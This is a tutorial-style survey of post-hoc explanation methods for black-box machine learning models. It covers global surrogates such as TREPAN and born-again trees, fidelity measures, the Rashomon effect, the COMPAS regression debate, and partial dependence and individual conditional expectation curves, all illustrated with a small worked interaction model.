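# Explaining black-box models from the outside: surrogates, partial dependence, attribution and local approximation

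## What a black box is and what it means to view one from outside

Post-hoc explanation methods use a separate procedure to interpret a trained machine learning model without changing it. The model takes inputs called features, such as an applicant's income, the pixels of a scan or the words of a review, and returns a prediction. Many models combine their features in too many steps for a person to follow, and the owners of some other models keep the steps secret. In both cases the model is called a black box, because people can observe its outputs but not how it arrives at them.

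To explain a black box from the outside, an analyst produces something smaller that a person can read. This could be a surrogate, which is a simpler model, such as a short decision tree, fitted to the black box's outputs either over all the data or only near one input. It could also be a partial dependence curve, which gives the model's average output when the analyst sets one feature to a chosen value and leaves the others as they are in the data. A third option is an attribution, which gives each feature a score meant to express how much it contributed to a single prediction. *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* (2018), a guide for practitioners, recommends applying several of these methods to any complex model and looking for results that agree. The results often disagree, partly because each method describes something different about the model.

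### Secret models and complicated ones

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses the term "black box" for a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. COMPAS, a score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate the risk of a new arrest, is proprietary. A deep neural network whose weights anyone can download is public but too complicated to comprehend. Disclosing a secret model would immediately make it understandable if its formula turned out to be short, but disclosure doesn't help people understand a network with a billion weights.

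Analysts also differ in how much access they have to the box. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) mentions two complications but sets them aside because the literature had so little on them. One is whether the analyst can query the box at will or has only a fixed set of past decisions, and the other is whether the analyst knows all the features the box uses. These differences matter because computing a partial dependence curve, for example, means running the model on many inputs that nobody ever submitted. The lender can do that, but a rejected applicant who has seen one output for one input cannot.

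An alternative to explaining a model afterwards is to build one that people can read. Guidotti and colleagues find that the field recognises only a few such forms, namely decision trees, rules and linear models. Rudin, who wants high-stakes decisions to rest on readable models rather than explained black boxes, describes them more generally as models constrained in form, for instance to use few features or to increase whenever a certain feature increases. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, judges a model by how well a given person can understand its decision process from the model alone. Even when a model is readable, its formula does not list the training examples that influenced it most, or the smallest change to an input that would reverse the decision. Outside methods are therefore useful on readable models too, which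 are also a good place to check those methods.

### From rule extraction to "interpretability"

Researchers were trying to explain trained neural networks before deep learning. In *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, Baron (1994) complained that networks appear as black boxes, and surveyed efforts to turn them into the if-then rules used by expert systems, the dominant style of artificial intelligence in the preceding years. Stephen Gallant's medical network connected symptoms, diseases and treatments. His program explained a conclusion by listing the units that supported it, sorting them by weight, and adding them to the "if" part of a rule until their combined weight exceeded that of everything left out. Doctors judged the resulting rules reasonable.

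Gallant's method reads the network's weights, so it can't be used on a black box. Saito and Nakano's method, described in the same survey, relies mostly on the outputs. It starts from one example that the network classes as positive, raises and lowers one input until the classification changes, does the same for every other input, and joins the resulting ranges with "and" to form a rule. The rule may be wrong in parts of the rectangular region it covers, because changing inputs one at a time doesn't show what happens when they change together. The method therefore excludes areas around known negative examples that fall inside the region. Almost every later method also has difficulty with features that act jointly.

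By 1995 there were enough rule-extraction techniques for Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) to compare them in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. They warned that networks might never realise their full potential without some capacity for explanation. In the same year, Craven and Shavlik (1995) presented TREPAN in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. The algorithm queries a network to grow a decision tree that imitates it.

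Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, drew nature as a black box that takes in input variables and produces responses. He divided statisticians into two cultures. The data modelers, 98% of statisticians by his estimate, assume a formula for what happens inside the box, such as a linear regression, and draw conclusions from its coefficients. The other 2%, along with many people in other fields, treat the inside as unknown and look for any function that predicts well. Their best functions, neural networks and random forests (which combine the predictions of many decision trees), are hard to interpret, so the model becomes a second black box alongside nature.

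Breiman argued that the goal is accurate information about how inputs relate to responses, and that a model need not be simple to supply it. He used data on 155 hepatitis patients, with 19 variables each. Logistic regression, a standard and fairly readable method, predicted survival with an error of 17.4%, and a random forest with 12.3%. He then scrambled the values of one variable at a time and recorded how much worse the forest's predictions became. Scrambling variables 12 and 17 did the most damage, whereas 7 and 11 had appeared most important from the regression's coefficients. A forest given only variable 12 or only variable 17 had an error of 14.3%, and one given both did no better, since the two are highly correlated. None of this required reading the forest's trees. This is one small data set, and predicting that everyone survives already gives an error of only 20.6%, but it shows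 that an opaque model can yield checkable information that a readable one missed.

By the mid-2010s, researchers were calling many kinds of model interpretable without agreeing on what the word meant. Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which extracts further information from a model that may stay opaque. It adds that the division is not absolute, since some post-hoc analyses try to uncover the significance of a model's parameters.

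Lipton distinguishes three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, but nobody can guarantee in advance that training a deep network will work on a new problem. A model can have one of these properties without the others. A linear model with thousands of features is not simulatable, and a deep enough decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Intuitive explanations of parameters can be unreliable even in a linear model. In one that predicts flu risk, the coefficient for vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes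 old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

These categories remain in use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts its candidate models by the same three properties, and caps the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. Lipton's practical demands also remain sound. He asks anyone who calls a model interpretable to fix a definition, and anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation to state its purpose and give evidence that it serves that purpose. He notes that people's accounts of their own decisions are post-hoc in this sense, because the process by which a person makes a decision may differ from the one by which they explain it.

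### A view as a map

It helps to have one word for all these procedures. A view is a procedure that turns a model $f$, a data distribution $D$ and sometimes one chosen input $x$ into an object $e$ that a person can read:

$$e = V(f, D) \quad \text{or} \quad e = V(f, D, x).$$

A view may produce a tree, a curve or a list of scores. A global view describes the model's behaviour over the whole dataset, without reference to a particular input. A local view takes an input $x$ and describes the prediction for $x$, or the model's behaviour near it. Guidotti and colleagues give similar formal definitions of three problems: finding a readable predictor that imitates the box on a whole dataset, explaining its output for a single record, and producing a picture or text that represents its behaviour, such as a curve of how the output responds to one input.

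The choice of distribution $D$ affects the result, though it is easy to overlook. A lender who averages a model's output over all applicants and a regulator who averages it over accepted customers can get different curves from the same model, and both curves are correct. Attributions similarly depend on their baseline, the reference input or distribution against which the analyst measures the scores. The claim that an applicant's income added 0.04 to the predicted risk means little unless the reader knows the baseline income. Some attribution methods satisfy completeness, meaning that their scores sum to the prediction minus the baseline output. If a model predicts a default risk of 0.30 for one applicant and 0.20 for the baseline, these methods' scores sum to 0.10, however they divide that total among the features.

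For surrogates the corresponding check is fidelity, the closeness of the surrogate's predictions to the model's outputs on stated data. Write $b$ for the black box, $c$ for the readable copy and $y_i$ for the true answer to record $x_i$. For a classifier, one simple measure of fidelity is the share of records on which the copy and the box agree, and accuracy is the share on which the copy is right:

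$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[c(x_i) = b(x_i)], \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[c(x_i) = y_i].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If a black box misjudges 30 loans out of 100 and a tree agrees with it on all 100, the tree has a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 70%, because a faithful copy must repeat the box's mistakes. Neither number shows how the box computes its answers.

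### Function, mechanism and world

An explanation of a model can describe its function (which output it gives for each input), its mechanism (the steps it takes to compute that output), or the world that produced the data. People often confuse these, but a statement that is true of the function may be false of the mechanism or the world.

Two programs can compute the same function by different mechanisms. Insertion sort and merge sort, for example, both take a list of numbers and return it in ascending order. Insertion sort takes the numbers one by one and slides each into its place among those already in order. From 4, 2, 3, 1 it builds 2, 4, then 2, 3, 4, then 1, 2, 3, 4, using six comparisons. Merge sort splits the list into 4, 2 and 3, 1, orders the halves to get 2, 4 and 1, 3, and then repeatedly takes the smaller of the two front numbers, using five comparisons in all. On a thousand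 numbers in reverse order, insertion sort needs 499,500 comparisons and merge sort fewer than 9,000. Yet their outputs are identical for every list, so an observer who sees only inputs and outputs can't tell which program is which, unless running time is counted as an output. Any view that depends only on the function must therefore be the same for both programs.

With real models the problem is usually worse, because the analyst checks that the surrogate agrees with the model only on some data, not on every possible input. Rudin describes a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history and does not use race. In the datasets she has worked with, race is correlated with both. A surrogate could therefore reproduce most of the model's predictions with a rule about race, and a reader would conclude that the model predicts an arrest because the person is black. But if only a person's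 recorded race were changed, the surrogate's prediction would change and the model's would not. The two are different functions that agree on the data, not just different mechanisms for computing the same function. Rudin argues that journalists at ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS when they fitted a linear model that depended on race and concluded that COMPAS did too.

A correct description of a model does not establish how the world works. Lipton recalls a model of pneumonia patients that assigned a lower risk of death to those who also had asthma, presumably because hospitals treated them more aggressively and more of them survived. A view that shows asthma lowering the predicted risk is correct about the function. Treating it as a medical finding is dangerous, because a hospital that used the model to decide who needs urgent care might withdraw the treatment that produced the pattern.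 Breiman had made the same general criticism of his fellow statisticians' regressions, whose conclusions describe the model's mechanism rather than nature's.

Good predictions do not close this gap, because many different models can predict equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same incident, and the set of models that predict about equally well on a task is now called the Rashomon set. He once trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, with new random starting weights each time, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test errors. Each gave a different picture of the data, so even a perfect view of one would describe only one of the 32 candidates.

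The philosopher Sullivan goes further, arguing that understanding a phenomenon through a complex model depends less on knowing the model's inner details than on having outside evidence that connects the features it relies on to the phenomenon. She calls a lack of such evidence link uncertainty. For a network that flags suspicious moles in photographs, medical research on what melanomas look like does more to justify using the network to learn about melanoma than a complete list of its weights would. Her claim is about understanding the disease, so someone who needs to know why the network failed on a particular photograph still has to examine the network.

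### What every view discards

A view of a model has to lose information, because a view that lost none would be as hard to read as the model. For example, a model with ten yes/no features has $2^{10} = 1024$ possible inputs. If its output is also yes/no, it could be any of $2^{1024}$ functions, or about $10^{308}$. If an explanation gives each feature one score on a scale with 100 levels, there are only $100^{10} = 10^{20}$ possible explanations. On average, each explanation therefore fits about $10^{288}$ different functions, and nothing in it distinguishes among them.

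A saliency map marks the pixels of an image that matter most to a network's output, but it doesn't show what the network does with them. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog with two such maps, one for the network's evidence that the picture contains a Siberian husky and one for its evidence that it contains a transverse flute. The two maps look essentially the same. Leblanc reproduces a comparison of two networks trained on handwritten digits, one with the correct labels and one with labels assigned at random. The second network had no rule about digits to learn, but its saliency maps resemble those of the first. A person shown only the map of a neatly outlined zero would think both networks recognised the shape.

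Readable models have the same weakness as summaries of data. Leblanc illustrates it with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that have nearly identical means, standard deviations, correlations and regression lines but look very different when plotted.

An explanation can leave out information and still be accurate. An average, for example, can be correct but useless for an individual. Readers go wrong when they infer more from an explanation than it contains. A curve, a tree and a list of scores each omit different information, so a reader has to know what a given view omits before drawing conclusions from it.

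### A small model with one interaction

A model simple enough to read makes the losses visible, because the reader can compare each view with the full truth. Let

$$f(a, b) = 2a + 6ab,$$

where the features $a$ and $b$ vary independently of each other and each takes values spread evenly between −1 and 1. The term $6ab$ is an interaction, a part of the output that depends on the features jointly and that no sum of one-feature effects can reproduce.

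Writing the formula as $f = a(2 + 6b)$ shows that $b$ determines how strongly, and in which direction, $a$ moves the output. When $b = 1$, the output rises by 8 for each unit of $a$. The effect shrinks as $b$ falls, vanishes at $b = -1/3$, and reverses below that, which happens in one third of cases. At $b = -1$, the output drops by 4 for each unit of $a$. The feature $b$ has no term of its own and acts only through the interaction, so it makes no difference when $a = 0$. Even this model has more than one possible mechanism. A program can compute $2a$ and $6ab$ and add them, or compute $2 + 6b$ and multiply by $a$, and the outputs are the same.

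A local view concerns a single input, such as $a = 0.5$, $b = -0.5$. The first term gives $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, the interaction gives $6 \times 0.5 \times (-0.5) = -1.5$, and the output is −0.5. At this input the effect of $a$ is reversed, so a small increase in $a$ lowers the output, although it would raise it across most of the range of $b$. The model's average output over the whole distribution is 0, so this prediction is half a unit below average. The +1 clearly comes from $a$, but the formula contains no rule for dividing the −1.5 between $a$ and $b$, which produce it together.

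## Global surrogates: replacing the model with a simpler copy

To build a global surrogate, an analyst first fixes a class $\mathcal{G}$ of models that people can read, such as linear formulas or decision trees with at most 15 splits, and then looks for the member of that class that disagrees least with the black box $f$ over the whole data distribution $D$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[L(f(x), g(x))\big].$$

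The loss $L$ is usually the squared difference when the output is a number. When the output is a class, the loss is 0 if the surrogate and the model agree and 1 if they disagree. The formula doesn't use the true answers, because the surrogate is meant to match the model's outputs. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, add a penalty for complexity, so that the search balances closeness to the model against the surrogate's size. Averaging the loss only over inputs near one chosen case gives a local surrogate instead.

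The share of agreements measures fidelity only for classifiers. For a numerical output the usual measure is

$$R^2(f, g) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - g(x))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))},$$

which equals 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a copy that does no better than always giving the model's average output. It can be negative, since a copy can do worse than that.

### Copying the small model

The model $f(a,b) = 2a + 6ab$ shows what a linear copy can lose. Because its two features are independent, the best coefficient for each is its covariance with the output divided by its variance. Both variances are 1/3. The covariance of $f$ with $a$ is $\mathbb{E}[2a^2 + 6a^2b] = 2/3$, so the coefficient of $a$ is 2. The covariance of $f$ with $b$ is $\mathbb{E}[2ab + 6ab^2] = 0$, so the coefficient of $b$ is 0. The best linear copy is therefore $g = 2a$, which omits the $6ab$ term.

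The terms $2a$ and $6ab$ have variances of 4/3 and 4. They are uncorrelated, so the output has a variance of 16/3. The copy captures only the variance from $2a$, so its $R^2$ is 0.25. A reader of the copy would conclude that $b$ is irrelevant, although $b$ determines the strength and direction of $a$'s effect.

A small decision tree does better. The usual algorithm splits on $a$ at 0 first, because the average output is 0 at every value of $b$, so splitting on $b$ first would gain nothing. It then splits both halves on $b$ at 0. The four leaves predict 2.5 when both features are positive, −0.5 when only $a$ is, −2.5 when only $b$ is, and 0.5 when neither is. The $R^2$ rises to 0.61, and the tree includes $b$, which the linear copy left out. At $a = 0.5$, $b = -0.5$, the tree matches the model's output of −0.5 exactly, while the linear copy gives +1. Stopping after one split would have given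 an $R^2$ of 0.19 and left $b$ out again.

### TREPAN

When a program learns a decision tree from data, each split divides the remaining records, so the program chooses the lowest splits from only a handful of examples. A program that copies a network can avoid this shortage by generating new inputs and having the network label them. Craven and Shavlik built TREPAN around this advantage, using the network as an oracle, a source of answers that the algorithm can query at any time.

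1. TREPAN passes every training record through the network and replaces the true label with the network's.
2. It starts from a single leaf and keeps a queue of leaves that it might split, each with a priority of reach × (1 − fidelity). Reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is the share of those on which the leaf already agrees with the network. A leaf that receives 40% of inputs and agrees on 90% of them has a priority of 0.04. One that receives 10% and agrees on half has 0.05, and goes first.
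3. At the chosen leaf it gathers the training records that arrive there and tops them up with invented inputs to at least 1,000. It draws a random value for each feature from that feature's distribution in the training data, subject to the conditions on the path from the root, and gets the network's class for the result.
4. It finds the single-feature split that best separates the network's classes, then tries to extend it into an "m-of-n" test, such as "at least two of these three symptoms".
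5. It closes a leaf once it is statistically confident that at least 95% of the inputs arriving there get the same class, and in the experiments it stops altogether at 15 splits.

Step 3 draws each feature separately, ignoring how features go together, so some of the invented inputs combine values that no real record would. The network still classifies these inputs, and the tree wastes part of its limited size copying those classifications.

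On four problems, Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree directly from the data. All figures are percentages of test cases.

| Problem | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
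| Congressional votes | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

TREPAN's copies were more accurate than the trees that C4.5 learned from the true labels, though on promoters the difference could be due to chance. The copies were also small, averaging 10 splits for protein-coding DNA, compared with 155 for C4.5's trees.

On promoters, the tree matched the true labels more often than it matched the network it was copying. The two disagreed on 14.3% of cases. With only two classes, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, and the accuracies imply that it was the tree about two times out of five. The tree therefore failed to reproduce some of the network's mistakes as well as some of its correct answers. Losing the mistakes helps prediction, but it makes the tree less useful for finding where the network goes wrong.

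Craven and Shavlik used the number of splits and symbols as a proxy for comprehensibility and did not test whether people understood the trees. Li, Song and colleagues (2022), who survey combinations of neural networks and trees, say that the original TREPAN handles only classification and that its m-of-n tests are awkward when there are many features. They also think ordinary decision trees could approximate the small networks of the 1990s but are too limited to approximate modern deep networks.

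### Better sampling, and readers

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, changed how the algorithm generates its inputs. They fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the training data, in which each component can represent a cluster of similar records. Features are independent within a component but can be related across the whole mixture, so the generated inputs keep some of the structure that TREPAN loses by drawing each feature separately.

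The tree then grows greedily, one split at a time. For a leaf that inputs reach under conditions $C$, the algorithm measures how mixed the black box's outputs are by

$$H(f, C) = \Big(1 - \sum_{y} \Pr[f(x) = y \mid C]^2\Big) \cdot \Pr[C].$$

The bracket is 0 if every input at the leaf gets the same class and 0.5 if two classes are equally common. For each leaf, the algorithm looks for the feature and threshold that reduce $H$ the most, then splits the leaf with the largest reduction. To estimate these quantities, it draws fresh inputs from the part of the mixture that satisfies $C$. An older method, the born-again trees of Breiman and Shang (1996), draws from the whole distribution and discards inputs that don't reach the leaf, so if one input in a thousand reaches it, the method discards about 999 of every 1,000 draws.

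On each of 12 combinations of dataset and model, the new trees matched the black box more closely than trees from CART, the standard greedy algorithm. Bastani and colleagues mostly measure fidelity to classifiers by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both missed positives and false alarms. The gains varied widely. F1 rose from 0.818 to 0.900 for a forest that predicts prostate cancer outcomes, but only from 0.967 to 0.970 for one that classifies skin diseases.

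Bastani and colleagues also checked whether their method extracts the same tree each time from the same model. They extracted ten trees from a random forest that predicts diabetes risk and counted, for each pair, the share of corresponding nodes with the same feature and threshold. With 20,000 samples per split the share was 0.67, against 0.25 for born-again trees, and with 2,000 samples it was 0.52 against 0.22. Even with the larger sample, two trees from the same forest differ at about a third of their nodes, so any particular node should be interpreted cautiously. They prove that with unlimited samples the trees converge, but to the greedy tree for the fitted mixture, which need not be close to the forest.

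Forty-six graduate students with a background in machine learning took part in the user study. Each answered questions about two copies of the diabetes forest, a 31-node tree and a rule list (a chain of if-then-else statements). The students did significantly better with the tree, although it was larger. When asked which part of the model applied to patients on arthritis medication, 91% answered correctly using the tree and 65% using the list. In a second comparison, on a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart, the tree's advantage was not statistically significant.

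The students' scores measure only how well people read the copy. To check whether the copy's answers hold for the forest, Bastani and colleagues computed the forest's answers to four of the five diabetes questions. The tree's answers matched the forest's on all four, and the rule list's matched on three.

### Whether a close copy mirrors the computation

Bastani and colleagues justify the approach by claiming that a tree which approximates the black box well "mirrors the computation" inside it. Fidelity can't support that claim, because it only measures how closely the outputs match. With enough leaves, a tree can approximate $2a + 6ab$ with an $R^2$ as close to 1 as desired, but it does so by comparing features with thresholds, without multiplying them. Someone who took the tree for the program's computation would think the program applies hundreds of separate rules, when it actually multiplies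 $a$ by $b$.

A close copy can still suggest what the black box's function looks like, and the analyst can then test the suggestion on the black box itself. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the diabetes tree classed those with any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, as low risk. Bastani and colleagues confirmed that both the forest and the data contained this pattern. A physician suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who may have advised them on reducing their risk. If so, the forest has the same flaw as the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk.

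A list with one importance score per feature did not show this effect, because it exists only in that subgroup. Abdominal pain correlates slightly positively with high risk across all patients, but negatively among those over 50 with high cholesterol. None of the branch's diagnoses was among the forest's 40 most influential features. The ability to show such subgroup effects is a strength of trees as surrogates. However, the forest predicted actual diabetes poorly, with an F1 of 0.24, so the finding is better evidence about how the forest makes predictions than about the disease.

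Checking a surrogate against the black box matters most when features are correlated. The copy of the pole-balancing controller used the cart's position, which in theory should not affect the right move. Since the simulation always starts from about the same place, position and velocity rise and fall together, and Bastani and colleagues suspect that the controller uses them interchangeably. But the tree could equally have picked up position as a substitute for velocity even though the controller doesn't use it, just as a surrogate can pick up race. To find out, one would have to run the controller with only the position changed.

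### Faithful to the model, wrong about the target

People also read surrogates as summaries of the task, on the reasoning that a network that predicts well, and a copy that matches it well, must both have found what matters in the data. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tested this with linear copies of neural networks. On a dataset of medical insurance costs, a linear copy had a fidelity of 0.92 to the network. The other scores are $R^2$ against the actual costs:

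| Model | $R^2$ on actual costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model fitted to the data | 0.78 |
| Linear copy of the network | 0.67 |

An analyst who wanted a readable formula for insurance costs would have done better to ignore the network. The network beat the plain linear model by only 0.09, and the copy missed 8% of the variance in the network's outputs. A copy can therefore match a network closely and still lose all of the network's advantage over a simpler model.

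Part of this result is guaranteed, because least squares finds the linear formula that fits the data best. On the same data, no other linear formula can beat it, including one that copies a network. The experiment adds the size of the shortfall, which is harder to accept. If all three models were fitted and scored on the same records, the difference between the two linear models, 0.11, would equal the part of the network's error that a linear formula could correct. The network's total error is only 0.13, so a simple linear correction would then raise its $R^2$ to 0.98. A reasonably trained network should already have captured that improvement. Scoring on separate test records could account for some of the gap, but Eshbaugh reports no error bars for this experiment. The exact figure of 0.67 therefore needs replication, though the distinction between copying a model and fitting the data doesn't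 depend on it.

### Fidelity depends on the inputs

Fidelity is averaged over a set of inputs, so the same copy can score well on one set and badly on another. Suppose an analyst studies $2a + 6ab$ only on records where $b$ lies between 0 and 1. The slope of $a$ there averages 5, so the best linear copy is $5a$, with an $R^2$ of 25/28, or 0.89. This fidelity looks reassuring, although the copy still omits $b$. Over the full range of $b$, the same copy has an $R^2$ of −0.31. At $b = -1$ the model's output is $-4a$, so the copy gets the direction of $a$'s effect wrong.

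Eshbaugh found something similar with house prices in California, training the network and its copy only on the middle 80% of districts by income. In that range, fidelity was about 0.65 and the copy predicted prices clearly worse than the network did. Fidelity fell to 0.29 in the poorest tenth of districts. In the richest tenth it was again about 0.65, but there the copy predicted prices better than the network did, a reversal that the fidelity score did not reflect.

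A copy can also have high average fidelity while missing every rare case. If a bank's model flags one application in 200 as possible fraud, a copy that never flags anything agrees with it 99.5% of the time, but it can't show an investigator what triggers a flag. Reporting fidelity separately for flagged and unflagged applications would reveal the problem, because fidelity would be 0% for the flagged ones. F1 would reveal it too, since it is 0 for a copy that finds no positives.

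### Exact copies of tree ensembles

One response is to require that the copy agree with the model on every input. Breiman and Shang introduced born-again trees to "find the tree that best represents f(x)" under a given distribution of inputs, as quoted in *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023). Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, drop the distribution and look for the smallest single tree that gives the same class as a random forest for every possible input.

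This is feasible because a forest has finitely many thresholds, which divide the space of inputs into boxes, or cells, where the forest's output is constant. The algorithm builds the best tree for a region from the best trees for its parts. If all the cells in a region have the same class, a single leaf is enough and the depth is 0. Otherwise, for each possible split, the algorithm adds 1 to the depth of the deeper subtree, and it keeps the split with the lowest total. It stores each answer for reuse and uses bounds to skip splits that can't produce a shallower tree.

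The obstacle is the number of cells, which reaches $10^{10}$ for ten features with nine thresholds each. Vidal and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. They also prove that even checking whether a proposed tree matches a forest is NP-hard. In their experiments, the running time grew exponentially with the number of features.

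The tests used six datasets and deliberately small forests of ten trees, each at most three splits deep. The forests had 51 leaves on average, while the exact copies averaged 567 when the algorithm minimised depth and 227 when it minimised the number of leaves. For a breast cancer dataset, the smallest exact copy took 23 minutes to find and had about 890 leaves, too many to be readable. For a forest trained on the COMPAS records, the copy took a fraction of a second to find and had 37 leaves, fewer than the forest's 47. A faster version of the algorithm still guarantees an exact copy, but not the smallest one, and it finished within a minute on a dataset with 50 features.

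Much of an exact copy describes inputs that never occur, such as a pregnant man, because the forest classifies those too. Vidal and colleagues therefore removed every split that had no training records on one side. This cut the trees to 33 leaves on average and lowered their accuracy only from 80.4% to 80.3%. But the trimmed trees are no longer exact, and they simplify the regions where an unprecedented case would fall. Vidal and Ferry describe a compromise in which the copy must match the ensemble exactly on all plausible inputs but may differ elsewhere, which requires the analyst to defend a definition of "plausible".

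An exact copy avoids the problem of substitute features because the algorithm builds it only from thresholds that the forest contains. If no tree in the forest tests a person's race, the copy can't either. But the copy still doesn't show how the forest reaches its answers. In an example with a dataset of wheat seeds, the copy's first split differs from that of every tree in the forest, and the copy reaches its answer without the vote that the forest always takes. The method also requires reading the forest's thresholds, so an outsider who sees only outputs can't use it. Vidal and colleagues consider exact copies of neural networks typically unattainable.

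### The COMPAS score

Outsiders who want to know how COMPAS works have only the scores that real people received, because they can't read its thresholds or submit invented defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* covers more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and compares their scores with whether they reoffended within two years. The score draws on 137 questions, none of them about race. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, gave ProPublica the basics of the formula but kept the calculations secret.

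The reporters fitted a regression to the scores, with race as one feature alongside prior crimes, age, gender and whether the person later reoffended. With the other features held equal, ProPublica found black defendants 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher risk score, and 77% more likely to get a higher score for risk of violent crime. The main article described the test as having "isolated the effect of race". Northpointe disputed the analysis.

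If we treat ProPublica's regression as a description of how COMPAS scores people, it is a linear surrogate, and its conclusions depend on its form. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, objected to its assumption that the score changes linearly with age. They tried to reconstruct parts of the COMPAS formula from the same kind of data and concluded that the relationship with age is not linear, although the creator of COMPAS had said it was. After they subtracted a curved age effect, the remaining score did not necessarily depend on race.

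A made-up example shows how a mistake about age can turn into a finding about race. Suppose a score depends only on age, and is 8 at age 20, 2 at age 40 and 2 at age 60. One group has equal numbers of people at each age, and everyone in a second group is 20. An analyst regresses the score on age and group, assuming a straight-line relationship with age. The best line through the first group gives 7, 4 and 1 at the three ages. Everyone in the second group scores 8 where the line gives 7, so the estimated effect of belonging to the second group, "controlling for age", is one point. The true effect is zero, since 20-year-olds in both groups score 8. Black and white defendants differ much less in age than these two groups do, but any age difference can produce the same kind of error when the regression uses the wrong curve for age.

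The objection has its own limits. ProPublica controlled for whether people later reoffended, which no score could have used because it hadn't happened yet. That control makes little sense for reconstructing the formula, but it does for comparing how COMPAS treats people who turn out alike, and a disparity between such people can be real even if the formula never refers to race. ProPublica also reported that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as being at higher risk of violent reoffending twice as often as white defendants, a comparison of errors that needs no surrogate. Rudin and colleagues answer that a model based only on age is just as unfair by the definition ProPublica chose. That may be a reason to question the definition, and perhaps the use of age as a basis for detention, but it doesn't remove the disparity in COMPAS's ratings.

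Their reconstruction is also fitted to recorded scores, and the journal version, *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, warns that COMPAS scores may often be miscomputed. If so, every model fitted to them copies some of the errors. The claim that COMPAS does not *necessarily* depend on race means only that an explanation without race also fits the scores, but this is enough to undercut the regression as evidence about the formula. To choose between the two explanations, someone would need the formula or permission to run COMPAS on invented defendants who differ in a single answer.

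## Partial dependence and other effect curves

An analyst who can run a model on invented inputs can study one feature by changing its value, holding the other features fixed and recording the output. This doesn't require a simpler copy of the model. An effect curve plots the model's output against the feature's value.

### Partial dependence

Jerome Friedman introduced the best-known effect curve, partial dependence, in 2001. It answers a question that *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) phrases roughly like this: if everyone had this value of the feature, what would the model predict on average? Write $x_j$ for the feature of interest and $x_{-j}$ for all the others. The partial dependence at a value $v$ is

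$$PD_j(v) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(v, X_{-j})\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(v, x_{i,-j}).$$

1. Choose a grid of values for the feature.
2. Take the first value and write it into every record, leaving the other features as they are.
3. Run the model on the altered records and average the outputs.
4. Repeat for each value on the grid and join the averages with a line.

The healthcare guide plots such a curve for the slope of one segment of a patient's electrocardiogram. The predicted risk is low for an upward slope and higher for a flat or downward one, so the curve looks like a threshold rather than a steady rise.

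In the small model $f(a,b) = 2a + 6ab$, setting $b = 0.5$ in every record makes the output $5a$, which averages 0 because $a$ does. The average output is also 0 at every other value of $b$, so the curve for $b$ is flat. For $a$, the interaction term averages out because $b$ has a mean of 0, so the curve is the line $2a$.

Both curves are correct answers to the question above. Whether the model uses $b$ is a different question, and it would be wrong to conclude from the flat curve that it doesn't.

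### One curve for each record

The simplest remedy is to draw a separate line for each record instead of averaging over the records. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) call each line an individual conditional expectation curve. The line for record $i$ shows $f(v, x_{i,-j})$ as $v$ moves along the grid, and the average of all the lines is the partial dependence curve.

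In the small model, a record with $a = a_i$ has the line $2a_i + 6a_ib$ for $b$. The slope, $6a_i$, ranges from −6 to 6 across records. Half of the lines rise and half fall, and they all cross at $b = -1/3$, where the output is 0 for every $a$. Some of the lines for $a$ also fall, although their average rises.

Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 records in which one feature raised the outcome when another feature was positive and lowered it by the same amount otherwise. They fitted boosted trees, a model that adds up many small decision trees. The partial dependence curve for the first feature was nearly flat, while the individual curves split into a rising group and a falling group. Real data can show a milder version of this pattern. In a random forest that predicts median house prices in Boston neighbourhoods, the average curve for the age of the houses declines slightly, but in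 some neighbourhoods the predicted price rises with age.

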